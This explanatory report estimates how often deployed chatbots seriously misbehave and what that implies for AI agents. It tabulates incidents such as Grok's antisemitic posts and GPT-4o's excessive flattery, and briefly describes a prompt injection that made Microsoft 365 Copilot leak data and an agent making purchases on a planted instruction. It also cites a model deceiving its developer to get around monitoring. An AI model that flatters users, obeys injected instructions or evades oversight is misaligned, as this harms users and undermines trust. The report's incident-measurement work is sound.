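# How Often Deployed Chatbots Seriously Misbehave, and What the Record Implies for AI Agents

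## What a serious behavioral incident is, and what a base rate can tell us

In early July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began including antisemitic tropes and conspiracy theories in its public posts. xAI's engineers reportedly rolled it back to an earlier version while they looked for the cause (Digital Watch, *Not just bugs*). How often do incidents like this happen, how bad do they get, and would the rate be the same for a model that takes actions as well as writing text?

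Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, which learn to continue text from very large collections of it. Developers then train the models further toward the behavior they want, but this training and the testing before release don't catch every problem. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) attribute surprises after release to emergent behavior, hostile users and unforeseen uses. Laboratory tests therefore cannot replace the public record of failures as evidence.

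The same models now also work as agents. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending email, over many steps with limited human approval. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to finish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes unauthorized purchases after reading an instruction that an attacker planted. Chatbots have been in public use for longer, so their record is the obvious source for a first estimate of what agents will do, though it may not be a good one.

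### What counts as a behavioral incident

A behavioral incident is an event in which a deployed AI system's own conduct caused harm or forced a correction. Events caused by outages, data breaches or users' deliberate misuse do not count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm, whether to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes alleged harms and near misses. Under California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced models, a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can be a "critical safety incident" before anyone is hurt, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Unlike the OECD's definition, the one used here includes events that forced a correction without causing harm.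 It excludes near misses that nobody had to correct, which the AI Incident Database includes.

Microsoft's Tay is a borderline case of a serious behavioral incident. The chatbot picked up language from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Microsoft shut it down 16 hours after its launch in March 2016 and blamed a coordinated attack by users who understood how it learned. Tay counts as an incident rather than just misuse because the attackers changed how it spoke to everybody else, whereas a fraudster who asks a model for a phishing email only gets the email he asked for. A reader who accepts Microsoft's account in full could still exclude it.

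In a security breach, the AI system is the target. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) applies this distinction to incident reports: safety work protects outsiders from the AI system, while security work protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. One borderline case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Ezell and colleagues describe how security testers sent it malicious instructions inside an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. This counts as a security breach because Copilot leaked the information by following an attacker's instructions.

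Outages are simpler in principle, because a system that is down is not behaving at all. Draft European guidance still treats downtime and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. Ezell and colleagues describe a case in between. A customer-service agent usually looks up a customer's order history, but a cap on requests sometimes blocks the lookup, and the agent then offers generic advice. The blocked lookup is an outage, but it would be conduct if the agent passed the generic advice off as advice about that customer's order.

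This report leaves out most factual errors because chatbots make so many that a list of them all would be useless. It counts an error only if someone was harmed by relying on it or if it forced the developer to change the system. Galactica, a science model that Meta released in 2022, is hard to classify. It invented scientific facts, which is an ordinary kind of chatbot error, but the fact that it was publicly available only briefly is a reason to count it. Two careful people could classify such cases differently, and a count that changes much when they do deserves little trust.

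Sidhu and colleagues list deciding where one incident ends and the next begins as an open problem. The same failure may recur, or one model may harm many people in many places. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases into 9,001 AI incidents of all kinds, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. It counted each harmful event or ongoing episode as one incident, together with any lawsuits and investigations that followed. This rule suits chatbots well because Grok's days of misbehavior in July 2025 count as one incident instead of one per post.

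Its drawback is that incidents differ enormously in size. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their software estimated that these entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 separate instances, nearly all from two entries.

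### When an incident is serious

An incident is serious when it meets at least one of three tests:

- it did documented grave harm to a person or to property;
- the developer withdrew, rolled back or restricted the system because of it;
- a court or regulator acted.

Drug regulators use a similar approach. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), the American edition of an international guideline, separates "serious" from "severe". Severity is the intensity of an event, so even a severe headache may have little medical importance. Seriousness depends on outcomes and actions, such as death, a stay in hospital or lasting disability. Two people can usually agree on whether a patient went into hospital, even if they may never agree on how bad a headache was. The guideline counts an event as "life-threatening" only if the patient was actually at risk of death, not if the event might have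 killed had it been worse. By the same reasoning, an alarming chatbot transcript with no consequences is not a serious incident.

The second test depends partly on how cautious the developer is, which is a weakness. Meta published a disclaimer after its BlenderBot 3 chatbot attacked the company's chief executive and insisted that Donald Trump was still president. Microsoft limited the length of conversations after its Bing chatbot declared its love to users. Only Microsoft's response was a restriction, so only the Bing case passes, though it is hard to argue that a difference in harm explains this. The test will therefore count more serious incidents at a cautious company than at a careless one with the same product.

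The third test works only where courts and regulators learn of incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 has postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies report little voluntarily. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match with securities filings from before and after the event, the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2%. Journalists, plaintiffs and users report most of the rest, and they notice some kinds of harm far more readily than others.

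### Reference classes and the outside view

To estimate how likely a new chatbot is to fail, a forecaster can study its training, tests and safeguards, or can set most of those details aside and ask how often similar systems failed. The second approach is called the outside view. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory behind it after finding that people who reason from the particulars of their own plans tend to underestimate costs, delays and risks. The outside view requires a reference class, which is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar enough to a future case to predict it. The base rate is how often an event occurs in that class, per unit of time or use.

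But every case belongs to many classes, and their rates differ. In June 2025, Grok was a chatbot, a chatbot that posted publicly on a social network, as Tay had been, and an xAI product. The latest failure in that last class was only weeks old. Ezell and colleagues recount how, in May 2025, a change to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer supplies with every conversation) led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Two forecasters could therefore have calculated correctly and still disagreed about the chance of a new failure within two months. One who used all chatbots as the class would have thought it unlikely, while one who used only xAI's chatbot would have thought it much more likely.

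A narrow class of incidents resembles the case at hand but contains few events, and broadening it adds events from systems that may have little to do with that case. The 9,001 incidents collected by Allmendinger and colleagues come to about 840 a year, but that figure is a weaker base rate for chatbot misbehavior than the number of incidents suggests. One of the incidents is a change to Google's search algorithm that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, which has no bearing on whether a chatbot will insult its users.

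No formula picks the right reference class. A forecaster can try several and see how much the answers differ, and can also state how the cases must be alike for the forecast to hold. The second exercise is more revealing for agents. The causes of chatbot failures, such as a bad update or a careless system prompt, exist for agents too, since the underlying models are the same. But the damage may not be limited in the same way, because an agent can act directly, while most kinds of harm from a chatbot required a person to read its words and act on them.

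### Events divided by exposure

A rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. Exposure can be counted in users, conversations, agent runs or single actions, and the choice changes the rate a good deal. Suppose a chatbot with 300 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's number in January 2025, causes six serious incidents in a year, and each user starts five conversations a week. (The incident and conversation figures are invented.) That is one serious incident every two months, one a year for every 50 million users, or one for every 13 billion conversations. If the chatbot grows to 850 million weekly users, as ChatGPT did by December 2025, and still causes six incidents a year, the rate per user falls by almost two-thirds.

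The best denominator depends on how the incidents arise. If every conversation has its own small chance of going wrong, the number of conversations is the natural choice, and doubling use will double the incidents. But some failures come from a change to the model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, which would have happened even with a tenth of the users. For failures of this type, the number of updates would be a better measure of exposure, but outsiders seldom know that number.

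Raw counts conceal all of this. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of recorded incidents mixes at least three quantities, which one can write roughly as

recorded incidents = share reported × exposure × harm per unit of exposure.

A doubling on the left side of the equation may come from any of the three terms on the right. The researchers' worked example concerns American users who sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and chatbots that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT, the researchers estimated that poor replies rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Incidents reported in the news therefore grew sixfold and poor replies grew by about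 two-thirds, while the estimated share of these conversations with a poor reply fell from 60% to about a third.

The levels in that estimate are probably too high, because OpenAI measured the share of poor replies on conversations it chose as challenging. The direction of change is more reliable, but not certain. When Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation using their rough error margins, use grew while the rate of harm fell in 59% of the outcomes. Another 32% could not be clearly classified, and in 10% the rate of harm rose.

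### What a handful of events can show

Serious incidents are few, and small counts jump about by chance. The standard tool for them is the Poisson distribution. It describes how many events turn up in a given amount of exposure when there are very many opportunities, each opportunity has a tiny chance of producing an event, and no event makes another more or less likely. If the expected count is μ, the probability of exactly y events is

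P(y) = e^(−μ) × μ^y / y!

The variance of the count equals its mean, so a process that averages nine events a year has a standard deviation of three and will commonly produce anywhere from six to twelve events in a year.

An observer knows the count and has to estimate μ. McGill University's *intensity rates* (2017), a set of biostatistics course notes, works through the case of six events. Six or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time if μ were 2.2, and six or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if μ were 13.06. These two values are the limits of the exact 95% interval, so six events are compatible with an expected count of about 2.2 to 13.1. Dividing both limits by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. Six incidents in three years are a rate of two a year, with an interval from 0.7 to 4.4.

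The limits for smaller counts, from McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, are wider still in proportion:

| Events observed | Lower 95% limit | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.22 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 8.77 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 10.24 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 11.67 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 13.06 |

The McGill notes include an example of people ignoring this, a 1989 newspaper story with a headline saying that the leukemia rate had tripled near a Canadian nuclear plant. The headline was based on two cases against an expected 0.57, a ratio of 3.5 with an interval from 0.4 to 12.6. The story's last paragraph mentioned a second plant, where 18 cases against an expected 12.8 gave a much more precise ratio of 1.4.

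Often the count is zero, particularly in tests of agents. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wrote for surgeons who reported series of operations without a single death, and reminded them of the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in N independent trials, the upper 95% bound on its probability is about 3/N, for N above 30. The derivation takes one line. If each trial has probability p, the chance of N trials without an event is (1 − p)^N; setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of very nearly 3/N. (The table has 3.69 and not 3 for zero events because its intervals keep 2.5% in reserve at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.)

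If an agent completes 3,000 runs without an unsanctioned action, meaning one the user or operator had not authorized, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 runs. A company that starts a million runs a day could then see up to a thousand unsanctioned actions daily. Even this bound assumes that someone would have noticed any unsanctioned action during the test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper from medicine, advises readers to respond to a claim of zero events by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

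Both tools assume that events are independent. The rule of three also requires the probability to be the same in every trial, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* specifies. The Poisson interval doesn't require a constant rate, because independent Poisson counts with different rates still add up to a Poisson count. An interval for the past total therefore remains valid even if some companies were more careful than others or the rate changed over the years. If the rate did change, though, the average may be a poor forecast, because the future may resemble the last year more than the first.

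Dependence between incidents is a more serious problem. The McGill notes give the example of plane crashes, whose yearly number may be close to a Poisson pattern, while the yearly number of deaths is not, because passengers die together. A bad chatbot update can likewise affect many users at once. Suppose that six reported incidents trace back to two faulty updates. There are then only two independent events, and the interval for them runs from 0.24 to 7.22. Its upper end is about thirty times its lower end, compared with about six times for six independent events. Counting episodes instead of victims removes some of this clustering, but some remains when rival companies copy the same training method or when one scandal prompts reporters to look for others.

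Results from agent tests cluster too. If the 3,000 clean runs were 100 tasks with 30 repetitions each, and the agent does much the same thing each time it repeats a task, the effective number of trials is closer to 100. The upper bound then rises from 0.1% of runs to about 3%.

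## Public chatbot failures since 2016: which ones count and how many a year

Eighteen widely reported chatbot failures since 2016 pass at least one of the three tests for a serious incident. The table dates each to the month when the public learned of it, because nobody knows when some of the behavior began. "Harm", "developer" and "authority" stand for the three tests in order, and "developer" also covers an organization that ran a chatbot it didn't build. A lawsuit counts as action by a court only once a court has ruled on it. A death counts as documented harm if it is certain and parts of the conversations are public, although whether the chatbot caused it is often still disputed.

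| Public since | System | Behavior | Tests met | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2016 | Tay (Microsoft) | Bigoted posts on Twitter | Developer | Learned from hostile users |
| 2017 | Xiaoice (Microsoft) | Criticism of the Chinese government | Developer | Unknown |
| Jan 2021 | Luda (Scatter Lab) | Slurs against minorities | Developer | Training on private chats |
| Nov 2022 | Galactica (Meta) | Invented scientific facts | Developer | Fabrication common to language models |
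| Feb 2023 | Replika (Luka) | Sexual replies, with no check on age | Developer, authority | Product policy |
| Feb 2023 | Bing, or "Sydney" (Microsoft) | Declarations of love, hostility | Developer | Long conversations |
| Mar 2023 | Chai | Encouragement of a suicidal user | Harm | Long conversations |
| May 2023 | Tessa (National Eating Disorders Association) | Diet advice to people with eating disorders | Developer | Supplier's upgrade to generated replies |
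| Feb 2024 | Air Canada's website chatbot | Wrong refund rule | Authority | Unknown |
| Feb 2024 | Gemini (Google) | Historically false images of people | Developer | Tuning for diversity |
| Oct 2024 | Character.AI | Intimate and harmful talk with minors | Harm, developer | Product policy |
| Apr 2025 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Excessive flattery | Developer | Training update |
| May 2025 | Grok (xAI) | "White genocide" in unrelated replies | Developer | System prompt edit |
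| Jul 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Antisemitic posts | Developer, authority | Change to its instructions |
| Aug 2025 | Meta AI | Romantic talk with minors and a vulnerable man | Harm, developer | Product policy |
| Aug 2025 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Reinforcement of suicidal thoughts and delusions | Harm, developer | Long conversations |
| Dec 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Sexualized images of real people | Harm, developer, authority | Product policy |
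| Mar 2026 | Gemini (Google) | Reinforcement of a man's delusions before his suicide | Harm | Long conversations |

Xiaoice counts as an incident, though many readers will think that it did nothing wrong. Digital Watch recounts that the chatbot reportedly went offline on the messaging service WeChat after criticizing the government, and returned with a design that avoided politics. Behavior counts as an incident if it forced a correction, whether or not the complaint was fair.

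The second ChatGPT entry covers many victims. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page lists complaints from the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, the mother of a Montreal web developer, and a Californian who survived an overdose after weeks of religious delusions. All of them blame ChatGPT for validating thoughts it should have challenged. The table treats these cases as one continuing episode because the complaints describe the same failing in the same product. But the boy in Lebanon died in April 2026, long after OpenAI had begun adding safeguards, so one could reasonably call his death a new incident.

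Grok's sexualized images are the hardest case to justify including, because users asked for them and the definition excludes deliberate misuse. But *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) traces the flood of images to an update in late December 2025, and Grok posted its results publicly on X, so xAI had changed what its system would do to strangers at anyone's request. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and xAI restricted its image tools. The European Commission has opened an investigation, which *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats as a test of existing European law. The British media regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still reporting on its own investigation in October. A British member of parliament has also asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop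 Grok*). Treating all this as misuse by X's users would lower the counts that follow by one.

### Failures left out

Six failures nearly meet the criteria but don't count. In 2024, New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners they could do things the law forbids, such as taking a cut of their workers' tips. The city added warnings and left the chatbot online. In November 2024, Gemini told a student in Michigan to "please die". Google said the reply broke its rules and that it had acted to prevent similar ones, but it withdrew nothing, and nobody documented grave harm.

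The other four came to light in 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case in which Yuanbao, a chatbot that the Chinese company Tencent built into WeChat, reportedly insulted a user who wanted help with faulty code. The AI Incident Database also has entries for a teenage hiker in British Columbia who needed a helicopter rescue after reportedly following directions from Anthropic's Claude, and for a student in North Carolina whom Gemini allegedly helped to plan suicide on a school laptop. Neither entry mentions a death or any restriction of the chatbot. In November, Apple removed Talkie AI, an app with 11 million monthly users, from its store after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). The developer test depends heavily on who acts first, since Talkie would have passed if its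 developer had taken it down before Apple did.

Tests by journalists and researchers are a different case because they involve no ordinary user. In *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, Stan (2026) describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a reply meant for people in a self-harm crisis. Nobody could find out who makes the toy. Brinsa reports in *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled* that Amazon pulled most of its chatbot toys for children after safety tests, and that eBay announced a ban. These tests are good evidence that the toys are unsafe, but including them would make the count rise whenever somebody ran more tests.

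Some of the best-known cases concern decisions by people. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier reviewed the suspect's violent chats and banned the account without telling the police. Any failure in that decision was the company's. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 concerned the legal basis for collecting data and the lack of age checks. Several people have reportedly consulted ChatGPT while planning attacks or hiding bodies, which counts as misuse unless the chatbot pushed them toward the crime.

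Courts have also punished many lawyers for filing briefs with citations that a chatbot invented. A literal reading of the authority test would include all of these cases, and they would far outnumber the other entries. The list excludes them because the courts acted against lawyers who had not checked their work. In the Air Canada case, by contrast, the tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares.

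### How many a year

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Over the next four years, to early December 2026, 14 of the 18 incidents became public, or 3.5 a year. The exact 95% Poisson limits for a count of 14 are 7.65 and 23.49, or 1.9 to 5.9 a year.

The yearly counts are four in 2023, three in 2024, six in 2025 and one in 2026, which are too small to show a trend in either direction. If the true rate had stayed at 3.5 incidents a year throughout, any given year would still have about a 14% chance of one incident or none. The rule for continuing episodes also lowers the 2026 count, because most of the deaths that families took to court that year concern ChatGPT and belong to an episode that became public in August 2025.

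The rate depends much more on the rule for inclusion. A strict rule could require an incident to pass two of the three tests, which leaves Replika, Character.AI, Grok in July 2025, Meta AI, the ChatGPT suicide and delusion cases, and Grok's images. A looser rule could add the six near misses. The loosest would count every case that the AI Incident Database groups under chatbots. Daniel Atherton, an editor there, put nine new entries in that group between February and April 2026, and 11 in the next roundup, for May to July.

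| Rule | Incidents | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two tests | 6 in four years | 1.5 | 0.55 to 3.3 |
| At least one test | 14 in four years | 3.5 | 1.9 to 5.9 |
| Near misses added | 20 in four years | 5 | 3.1 to 7.7 |
| Database's chatbot group | 20 in six months | 40 | 24 to 62 |

The highest rate is about 27 times the lowest, while the two ends of the interval for the one-test rule differ by a factor of about three. The choice of rule therefore affects the rate more than the uncertainty under that rule does, so a rate of chatbot failures is hard to interpret without the rule behind it. Unlike the other rows, the last row counts entries by when editors added them, often long after the event, and gives each victim a separate entry. It includes at least four people who consulted ChatGPT about attacking someone or concealing a killing.

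The one-test rate of about 3.5 a year is the most useful for forecasting how often a chatbot will force its developer to retreat or do grave harm that becomes public. It is probably too low, because the list contains only failures that drew wide attention. If a small company quietly switched off a misbehaving customer-service bot, that failure would meet the developer test but would not be on the list.

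### Developers compared

The next table repeats the one-test count for companies with a general or companion chatbot. Its second column gives the years each company offered such a chatbot to the public, starting no earlier than ChatGPT's release.

| Developer | Years | Incidents | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 3.1 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.20 to 2.8 |
| Google | 3.7 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.06 to 2.0 |
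| OpenAI | 4.0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.06 to 1.8 |
| Meta | 3.2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.01 to 1.7 |
| Microsoft | 3.8 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.01 to 1.5 |
| Character.AI | 4.0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 1.4 |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.1 |

These intervals overlap almost completely. xAI's rate is about twice OpenAI's, but if the two companies had the same underlying rate, xAI would still have three or more of their five incidents about 38% of the time. Anthropic has no incidents, which is compatible with a true rate of one a year, the rate observed for xAI. A single entry may also represent a lot of harm. Character.AI has only one entry, but it covers several families' cases. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company was bankrupt by October 2026.

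OpenAI had fewer incidents than its share of chatbot users would predict. Mengesha and colleagues put that share at about 80% at the start of 2024 and about 60% at the end of 2025. If incidents were proportional to use, even the lower share would have given OpenAI about eight of the 14. It had two, while xAI had three with far fewer users. Part of the gap comes from how the table counts incidents, because it groups many ChatGPT users' cases into one episode. The rest suggests that the number of incidents on such a list depends more on how a developer changes and supervises its chatbot than on how many people use it.

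### What set the failures off

The immediate causes of 13 of the 14 incidents fall into four groups. The other, the Air Canada case, is unclassified because nobody has publicly explained why the chatbot got the rule wrong.

Edits to a chatbot's instructions caused two incidents, both at xAI. In May 2025 someone changed Grok's system prompt, and in July an update added instructions that encouraged Grok to echo the tone of extremist posts. Such edits need no new training and take effect for every user at once. If someone notices the problem, the developer can undo the edit just as quickly.

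Changes to the model or its training caused three of the failures. One came from OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people in its images, and the tuning also affected historical scenes where it made no sense. Tessa first used replies that experts had written in advance. Its supplier then added generated text, which recommended counting calories to people with eating disorders. In each case the developer was trying to make a reasonable improvement and missed or underrated a side effect when checking the change before release.

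Four incidents arose in long conversations: Bing's, Chai's, the ChatGPT suicide and delusion cases, and Gemini's in Florida. Mengesha and colleagues mention that some of the users who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, and that models differ in how much their behavior degrades in conversations that long. Testers who check only short exchanges will not see this degradation. Developers also can't say when the fault began, because it was always there for the minority of users who talked long enough.

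Product policy accounts for the remaining four cases. Replika and Character.AI offered intimate characters to users who might be children. An internal Meta document expressly permitted romantic conversation with minors. xAI let Grok edit photographs of real people on request. In these cases the chatbots did roughly what their developers had allowed, so better training alone would not have prevented the harm. Character.AI could also be classified under long conversations, because Mengesha and colleagues describe character platforms as designed to engage users by agreeing with them.

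Five of the 13 incidents began with a datable change to instructions or training. A developer that updates its chatbot every week runs this risk more often than one that updates it twice a year. The risk of long-conversation failures grows with the number of people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Tay failed because it learned live from whoever talked to it, and no incident after 2022 had that cause.

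### Where the incident databases get their cases

Several organizations keep much longer lists. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles they come across. Human editors then merge reports about the same event. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions in spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. The database held 1,460 incidents then. By mid-November the newest entry on its home page was number 1828, and by the end of the month entry numbers had reached at least 1846.

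The database is growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new entries for August to October 2025. Later roundups covered 108 in winter, 109 in spring, and 148 for May to July 2026. Some of that growth comes from editors looking for more cases. After seeing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backward in time, which added a cluster of Kosovo entries to the summer batch. Atherton warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurred. The summer batch also included some older chatbot cases.

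The OECD's automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gets groups of articles about the same event from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards that could lead to harm, and everything else. In spring 2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or 14,530 in all. The running total had reached about 17,048 by mid-September and, according to the OECD's *AIM* page, about 18,935 around November 10, an increase of roughly 34 a day over eight weeks.

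Few of these are failures of an AI system in any ordinary sense. In the entries for November 10, the software classed the airline Qantas cutting 850 jobs as an incident, because AI had contributed to the decision, and Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts as a hazard. The software also processes news in four-day windows, so it may count a follow-up article a week later as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the Monitor for American chatbot cases involving self-harm in 2025 and got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases were left.

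Another public repository, AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), was started by Charlie Pownall in 2019 and includes disputes over systems as well as harm caused by them. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by type and severity. Because it collects no cases of its own, agreement between the two totals doesn't confirm either one. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial in which two experts rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so disputes over severity are evidently not limited to chatbot incidents.

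Nearly all of this material starts as news, so the totals rise when journalists write more about AI. Booth found that the number of reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflected closer media scrutiny. The OECD's chart supports this reading, because incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as their number has grown.

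Press attention does not follow severity either. The AI Incident Database has 11 reports on Luda's slurs but only one on the man who died after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona that had given him an address. Mengesha and colleagues expect slow or private harm to be among the incidents least likely to enter a database, and a shocking reply from an American chatbot to be among the most likely, because it is sudden, in English and obviously the work of AI. The list of 18 has the same bias, so it probably overstates the share of failures that look dramatic in a screenshot.

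Our World in Data cautions in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the database keeps revising its counts for past years. For example, the Californian survived his overdose in March 2025, but his case entered the database only between May and July 2026, after he had sued. A chart that ends with last year will therefore tend to undercount incidents in its most recent years.

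### Estimating what nobody reported

In the scheme of Mengesha and colleagues, an incident must pass through six stages to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize AI as its source and record it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. Losses at these stages compound. If, for illustration, 70% of cases survived each stage, only 12% would enter the database. If 90% survived each stage, about half would.

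Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases are missing. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the whole population they had caught the first time. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients. If list A has n₁ cases, list B has n₂, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

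N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose two incident databases have 20 cases each, and 16 cases appear in both. Database A then contains 80% of database B's cases. If A also contains 80% of all cases, its 20 cases imply a total of 25. The two databases together contain 24 different cases (20 + 20 − 16), so by this estimate only one is missing.

The step from "80% of B's cases" to "80% of all cases" assumes independence, meaning that a case in B is no more likely than any other to be in A. Databases that draw on the same news break this assumption. Suppose there were 100 incidents, newspapers covered 25 of them, and each database independently picked up 80% of those 25 and none of the rest. Each would have 20 cases, they would share 16, and the formula would again give 25, which is only the number of incidents that newspapers covered. The other 75 would be in neither database, and the large overlap would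 make both look nearly complete.

Mengesha and colleagues judge that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's Monitor probably share a large part of their sources. Any estimate based on the two would therefore tend to be too low, perhaps by a wide margin. For example, the researchers found six individual self-harm cases from 2025 in the AI Incident Database and three in the Monitor. They did not publish the overlap, but if all three had been among the six, the formula would give 6 × 3 / 3 = 6, meaning that no cases were missing. That would have been wrong, because the database added the Californian's overdose only later.

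Dependence between lists can also push an estimate upward. If one database specialized in English-language news and another in Balkan news, they would share few cases, and this small overlap, m, would make the estimated total, N, too large. Analysts with three or more lists can model some of these relationships, but modeling can't account for cases that had no chance of entering any list. A better second list would come from outside the press, such as from hospital records, complaints to developers, or confidential reports to a regulator.

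### What companies must report

The law is beginning to require such reports, but only narrowly. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk", have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so since August 2, 2026. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers those that lead directly or indirectly to a person's death, so a suicide like those in the ChatGPT lawsuits could qualify. The postponed duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, will apply from December 2, 2027, but most chatbots aren't in that category.

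Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Probably none of the failures in the table came near that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control.

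None of these laws yet gives outsiders a usable count. Mengesha and colleagues point out that European reports go to different authorities, none of which has a duty to combine or publish them. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents. Australia may add such a requirement, since its prime minister announced a regulator in November 2026 that is meant to require rapid reporting.

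A less prominent California law, SB 243, comes closer to providing the data needed to count chatbot harm. From July 1, 2027, it requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from those reports. This would give researchers a figure that does not depend on press coverage, although referrals are not failures, and a careful company may well report more of them than a careless one.

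## How common harmful behavior is per user and per conversation

Court cases and news reports reveal failures, but they can't show how many conversations went well. Developers have that information in their logs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates from ordinary use. Some of these figures count users in distress and others count bad replies from the chatbot, and the two are easy to confuse.

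### Users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of a crisis or of unusual attachment while using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these shares for a typical week:

| Possible sign | Share of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
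| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users appear in more than one row. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two rows at 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

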